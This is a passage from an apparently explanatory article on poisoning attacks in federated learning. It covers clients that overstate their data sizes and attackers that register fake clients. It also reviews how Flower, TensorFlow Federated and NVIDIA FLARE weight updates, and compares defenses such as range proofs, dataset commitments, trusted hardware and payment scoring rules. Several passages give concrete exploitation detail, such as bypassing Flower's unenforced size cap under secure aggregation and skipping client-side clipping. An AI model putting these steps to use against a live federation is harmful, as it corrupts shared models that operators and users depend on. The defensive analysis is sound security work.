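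They also tested a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The images help the attacker estimate what honest updates look like and shift the malicious ones as far as the averaging rule allows. Fake clients without any data instead push the shared model towards a random, useless one.

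The experiments on CIFAR-10 started with 1,000 real clients holding non-IID data, and the server sampled 25 clients per round. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points when about 10% of all clients were malicious. All four rules gave every client equal weight, and the server gave the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum the exact number of attackers in each round as input.

| | 112 fake | 1 compromised, 110 fake | 5 compromised, 106 fake | 100 compromised |
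|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $112 | $111 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Norm bounding | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

One compromised client made the fake clients much more harmful, especially against Multi-Krum, which had almost completely excluded fake clients without data. With five, the damage was close to that of an attack using 100 compromised clients. The generated images were essential, because when the attacker gave the fake clients copies of the stolen images instead, the estimated honest updates were too similar to guide the attack, and Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points.

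The damage also depends on the task. On FEMNIST, with 3,400 real clients, adding 378 fake clients without data (10% of the federation) lowered the median's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

An attacker can also defeat truncation by adding enough fake clients to exceed the share of attackers that the server expects. If there are 1,000 honest clients and the server allows for 10% of all clients being malicious, the attacker can add 251 fake clients instead of 112 and reach 20%. The extra clients cost $139 at the study's prices. At twice the expected share, truncation may leave even enormous claims unchanged, as in the earlier example with 20 attackers among 100 clients.

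A cap on data sizes therefore protects a federation best when fake clients are hard to register. Mozaffari and colleagues consider many fake clients unrealistic for well-protected applications such as Google's Gboard keyboard or Apple's Siri, but possible for those built on less secure third-party software. A cap of 40 samples raises the price of 2,000 samples' worth of weight from $100 to $5,000 if an attacker can use only compromised clients, but from $1 to only $50 if fake clients can join freely.

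## How today's systems take data sizes from clients, and ways to check them

A cap on data sizes can make an attack harder, but three widely used federated learning frameworks do not apply one by default. Flower and TensorFlow Federated weigh each client by the number of examples it reports, and NVIDIA FLARE weighs it by the number of training steps it reports.

### Flower

In Flower, an open-source framework, each client sends a number named num-examples along with its update. The reference page for Flower's *FedAvg* shows that the server uses this number as the client's weight unless the operator chooses another field. None of the settings limits the number a client can send. Before averaging the replies, the server checks only that the expected records have arrived and are consistent, according to Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025).

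The server sees the data size each client claims, so an operator could add truncation with a few lines of code. Switching to a robust rule may help less than expected. Multi-Krum normally gives equal weight to the updates it selects, so false sizes did not affect it in the experiments of Yi and colleagues. The version in Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) selects updates by distance alone but then weighs them by num-examples. Suppose it keeps 45 clients: 44 honest ones with 20 samples each and one attacker that claims 2,000. Equal weights would give the attacker 2% of the average, but Flower's version gives it 69%.

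Flower's *flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedmedian* (2025) counts every client once when it takes the median, and uses num-examples only to average the performance figures that clients report. A false size therefore cannot change the model, but it can mislead the operator about how well the model works.

### TensorFlow Federated and NVIDIA FLARE

TensorFlow's *tff.learning.algorithms.build_weighted_fed_avg* also weights clients by their number of examples by default. The only other built-in option in *tff.learning.ClientWeighting* is to weight all clients equally.

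TensorFlow's robust option, *tff.learning.robust_aggregator*, weights updates by data size unless the operator turns this off. Before weighting them, it replaces extremely large updates with zeros and shortens long ones, so a client that claims a false size still gets the full weight for it, as with norm bounding. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* suggests a maximum length near the 80th percentile, which would shorten about a fifth of the updates.

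NVIDIA FLARE instead weights each client by the number of training steps the client says it took in the round, or by 1 if it reports none, according to NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.base_fedavg* (2023). The server checks only that the reply contains model parameters. The code that computes the average, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.aggregators.weighted_aggregation_helper* (2025), puts no limit on the weight.

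Steps are proportional to data size only if all clients use the same batch size and make the same number of passes over their data. A client with 900 samples takes 29 steps per pass with batches of 32 and 90 steps with batches of 10, so an honest client can triple its weight by accident. According to NVIDIA's *Bring your own components for federated learning*, the company's older medical toolkit also weighed clients by training iterations, following a real-world project on breast density.

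FLARE's operators can also set a weight for each named participant, as described in NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.aggregators.accumulate_model_aggregator module*. FLARE still weights by reported steps by default, so an operator who wants fixed weights also has to account for the reported step count.

### Phones and hospitals

Fixed weights suit a federation of a few hospitals or banks. The members can agree on each one's data size in a contract and have an auditor count the records. The server then uses the agreed sizes and ignores any size a client reports with an update. The count goes out of date as hospitals treat new patients, so the contract has to set dates for repeat audits.

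None of this works for millions of anonymous phones, because the operator has no contract with their owners that it could realistically enforce and cannot visit them to count samples. TensorFlow's tutorial *Federated Learning for Image Classification* lets readers look through simulated clients' data, but warns that doing so would be impossible in real production. An attacker may also be able to register fake clients, which is not a problem when auditing a known list of members.

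A limited search found no documented case of a client inflating its data size in a real deployment. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because the default software would not detect it. FLARE's averaging code, for example, keeps each participant's weight only until it has computed the average. An operator that kept these weights longer could at least look for sudden jumps, or for many clients that always claim the same size.

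### Secure aggregation hides the individual sizes

Even this simple check is impossible if the server cannot access the individual sizes. Flower's *SecAggPlusWorkflow* describes how secure aggregation hides them. Each client multiplies its model parameters by its data size w, then adds random masks to both w and the multiplied parameters before sending them. Each pair of clients agrees on a mask that one adds and the other subtracts, so it cancels in the sum. Each client also adds a private mask, which the other clients help the server remove from the total.

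The server gets the sum of the data sizes and the sum of the weighted parameters. Dividing the second sum by the first gives only an approximation of the FedAvg result, because the clients clip and round their parameters before masking them. These sums are not enough for truncation, which needs each client's data size, or for Krum and FedRA, which need the distances between individual updates.

A single false claim is hard to detect from the total data size. In the MNIST federation of Yi and colleagues, 50 clients hold an average of about 1,000 images each, with a standard deviation of about 1,270. An attacker that claims 1,813 images raises the total by only 1.4 standard deviations, and one honest client can add 6,820 images.

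Flower's documentation describes the max_weight setting, 1,000 by default, as the maximum weight of any client's update, but the client code does not enforce it. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.client.mod.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_mod* (2025), a client whose size exceeds the maximum logs a warning about possible overflow but still uses the larger size. If 45 honest clients have 20 samples each, an attacker that claims 2,000 gets 69% of the weight. The attacker would get 53% if the software capped the claim at 1,000, but a malicious client could remove the cap because it controls its own software.

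Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_workflow* (2025) shows that the server receives a readable copy of each client's num-examples. Nothing links this copy to the masked size, so an attacker can report 20 examples in the readable copy and use 2,000 in the masked one. Adding Krum or a median at this stage would not help, because the server has already replaced every client's parameters with the same average.

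TensorFlow Federated also relies on clients to limit their own numbers. If the operator hides the data sizes as well as the updates, the documentation recommends a fixed maximum size. A simpler set-up hides only the weighted updates and clips each of their values, usually at about twice the 95th percentile of recent values. Clipping can weaken a false claim because it shrinks the attacker's weighted update but not its claimed size, which still counts in the denominator of the average. Suppose 45 honest clients with 20 samples each send updates that raise a parameter by 1, and one attacker claiming 2,000 samples sends an update that lowers it by 1. Without clipping, the average change is −0.38. If weighted values are clipped at 40, the attacker contributes −40 instead of −2,000 and the average is 0.30, so the attack slows training instead of reversing it. But clients do the clipping themselves,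 so an attacker can skip it and keep the full effect.

Li, Beutel and colleagues (2022) designed Salvia, an earlier version of secure aggregation for Flower, for participants that follow the protocol but may try to learn other clients' secrets. This threat model does not cover clients that lie about their data size.

### RFLPA runs a robust rule on hidden updates

A server can still filter hidden updates if the clients do part of the computation for it. Mai, Yan and Pang, in *RFLPA*, presented such a method at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The server needs a small, clean data set of its own, for which they suggest about 200 samples. Each round has four steps:

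1. The server computes an update g₀ on its own data and sends it to the clients. Each client scales its own update to the length of g₀, splits it into coded shares and sends these to the other clients. A few shares reveal nothing, but enough of them together determine the update.
2. The clients use the shares to compute how closely each update agrees with g₀, and how long it is, still in coded form.
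3. The server decodes only these results. It checks that no update is longer than g₀ and gives each client a trust score.
4. The clients weigh the shares by the trust scores and add them up. The server decodes the total, which gives it the weighted average but no individual update.

The trust score is the cosine similarity between the client's update and g₀, or zero if the similarity is negative. These scores are the aggregation weights. The rule does not use data size, so a client gains nothing by overstating it.

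Honest clients with more data still get slightly higher scores, because their updates are less noisy. Suppose the noise in an update from 100 samples is as long as the true gradient, and g₀ is almost exact. In a model with many parameters, the expected similarity is then about

1/√(1 + 100/q)

which is 0.41 for 20 samples and 0.98 for 2,000. The larger client gets 2.4 times the weight of the smaller one, compared with 100 times under FedAvg. RFLPA is therefore likely to waste much of the information from large clients when data sizes are long-tailed.

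An attacker with no data can still earn a good score, because it receives g₀ and can choose an update at any angle to it. An update at 45 degrees scores 0.71, well above the honest client with 20 samples. At that angle, the part of the update perpendicular to g₀ also has the most influence on the average.

In their main experiments, Mai and colleagues tested random noise and label flipping, but not an attack of this kind. With 30% of clients sending noise on CIFAR-10, RFLPA reached 69% accuracy, compared with 47% for the trimmed mean and 13% for FedAvg. Without attackers, it reached 74%, two percentage points below FedAvg. RFLPA required each client to exchange about 82.5 megabytes per round for a model with 1.6 million parameters. The plain update would take 6.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

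The same kind of computation could in principle truncate hidden data sizes. The server has to rank the sizes to find the threshold. Mai and colleagues note that the number of communication rounds needed to rank hidden values is proportional to the logarithm of their range. For sizes up to 10 million, that is about 24 rounds. This would be a heavy burden if the server had to find a median for every model parameter, but here it would rank only one number per client.

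### Proving that a size is below a limit

Shi and colleagues assume that a server that notices an unusually large claim can ask the client to prove that its update came from that much data, but they do not say how the client could prove it. Several cryptographic methods partly solve this problem, and range proofs need the fewest resources.

The client first sends a commitment, a coded value that fixes its data size q without revealing it. It then sends a range proof, which shows that q is below a limit. To build the proof, the client can write q in binary and prove, without revealing the digits, that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent q. With ten digits, q cannot exceed 1,023. Modern range proofs take up less than a kilobyte, and a server can check one in milliseconds.

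The client also has to prove that it used the same q under the mask. Otherwise it could prove that one number is small and multiply its update by another, as in Flower. This second proof has to cover every model parameter, so it takes much more computation than the first.

A range proof makes a cap enforceable under secure aggregation, but it does not show that the claim is true. If the limit is 1,023, a client with one sample can claim 1,023, pass the check and get the weight of 1,023 samples. The server also has to choose the limit without seeing the sizes. A low limit wastes data from honest clients with large datasets, as truncation does.

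### Committing to a data set

A client can also commit to its whole data set before training. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every sample, then hashes these in pairs until only one hash is left. The client sends only this last hash, typically 32 bytes long, to the server. The server can later ask to see the samples at random positions in the data set. For a data set of 2,000 samples, the client proves that a sample belongs to the commitment by sending 11 more hashes along with it, or about 350 bytes.

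A few checks are enough to catch a client that left positions empty. If the client has 1,600 samples but claims 2,000, each check has a 20% chance of hitting an empty position, and 21 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it claims 2,000 but has only 20, a single check has a 99% chance.

Someone has to look at the samples. Showing them to the server defeats the purpose of federated learning, although a hospital might show them to an auditor. The commitment also doesn't prove that the client trained on those samples or sent the update it computed.

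### Proving the training itself

A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap by letting the client show the server that a computation was correct without revealing the input data. In a proof of training, the client shows that it started from the current model, ran the agreed training program on the committed samples and obtained the update it sent. The server can then rely on the number of samples the program processed, or on the number of steps, which FLARE uses as the weight.

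Such a proof would stop LIE and Optimize, whose updates do not come from the agreed training program, but not label flipping.

The main burden is on the client, which has to turn every multiplication and addition in its training into part of the proof. This usually takes far more time and memory than the training itself. A hospital with its own servers might manage it for a small model, but it is hard to justify on a phone that trains in the background.

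### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The hardware can sign a certificate that identifies the program running there. If a client trains its model in this area, the program can count the samples and attach a signed total to the update. The signed total proves roughly what a proof of training would, with much less computation, as long as the hardware is secure.

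The server can use trusted hardware too. Clients send their encrypted updates and data sizes to the hardware's sealed area, where a program decrypts them, truncates the sizes or runs FedRA, and releases only the average, so the operator never sees an individual update. This removes the conflict between privacy and filtering, but it doesn't verify the sizes that clients claim.

Trusted hardware requires every participant to trust its manufacturer, and every client that counts its own data needs a suitable device. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the hardware's sealed areas, for example by measuring how long operations take. Shi and colleagues list trusted hardware among the efficient techniques for protecting updates, but warn that such techniques may not keep private information completely safe.

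### Copied and invented samples

All these methods count samples, but none can detect whether a sample contains new information. A client with 20 images can store each one 100 times and truthfully report 2,000 files. A commitment, a proof of training and a trusted counter would all confirm that number.

Checking for identical hashes catches exact copies at best, because changing one pixel in an image changes its hash. Even exact copies will have different hashes if clients add random data to each sample before hashing it, as they normally do to stop the server from guessing the contents. Generated images are even harder to rule out. Signatures made by a camera or medical scanner could show that a sample came from a real device, but a client could still photograph the same object 100 times.

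Copying examples can do more damage than reporting a false number, because the client takes more training steps and so sends a larger update as well as getting more weight. But copying requires extra computation, which reporting a false number does not, and if the system requires a proof of training, the client has to prove every step.

The copies do not make the update more accurate. The average gradient over 100 copies of 20 images is the same as over the 20 images, so its variance is still σ²/20. A statistical test such as FedRA's can therefore detect a mismatch with the claimed data size that none of the proofs detect, although the difference may be too small to distinguish the client from honest clients with unusual data.

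### Paying clients for data

Clients may overstate their data sizes even if they don't want to harm the model. They have a reason to do so if a server pays per reported sample, or if hospitals share credit for a model according to how much data each contributed. Shi and colleagues recommend basing rewards on other measures as well, such as the quality of the client's model, its computing resources and its past behaviour. They also point out that all clients receive the same final model, so a client that does little work benefits as much as one that does a lot.

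Paying clients per sample can be safe if audits carry a large enough penalty. If an audit has a 5% chance of catching a false claim, the penalty must be more than 20 times what the client gained by lying.

Without audits, the server can make the payment depend on both the claim and the update. Statisticians use scoring rules to reward forecasters for stating their uncertainty honestly, and the same mathematics works for data sizes. Take a single model parameter, and let d be the difference between the client's update and an independent reference, such as the average of the other clients' updates. If the reference has variance v and the client claims x samples, the server pays according to the score

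−ln(s) − d²/(2s²), where s² = σ²/x + v

A client that really has q samples produces an average d² of σ²/q + v. Its expected score is highest when s² equals this average, which happens only when x = q. A client that trains honestly therefore does best by reporting its true data size.

Suppose σ² = 1 and v = 0.001. An honest client with 20 samples has an expected score of 0.99, and one with 2,000 has 2.75, so clients with more data earn more money. If the client with 20 samples claims 2,000, its expected score falls to −13.7. Copying its samples does not help, because copies do not reduce its error.

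The result assumes IID data and a client that cannot predict the reference. A client that guessed the other clients' average, perhaps from the previous round, could claim a large data set without training. A client with unusual data would lose money. An attacker that wants to ruin the model may not care about the payment. The server also needs to know each client's d, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.
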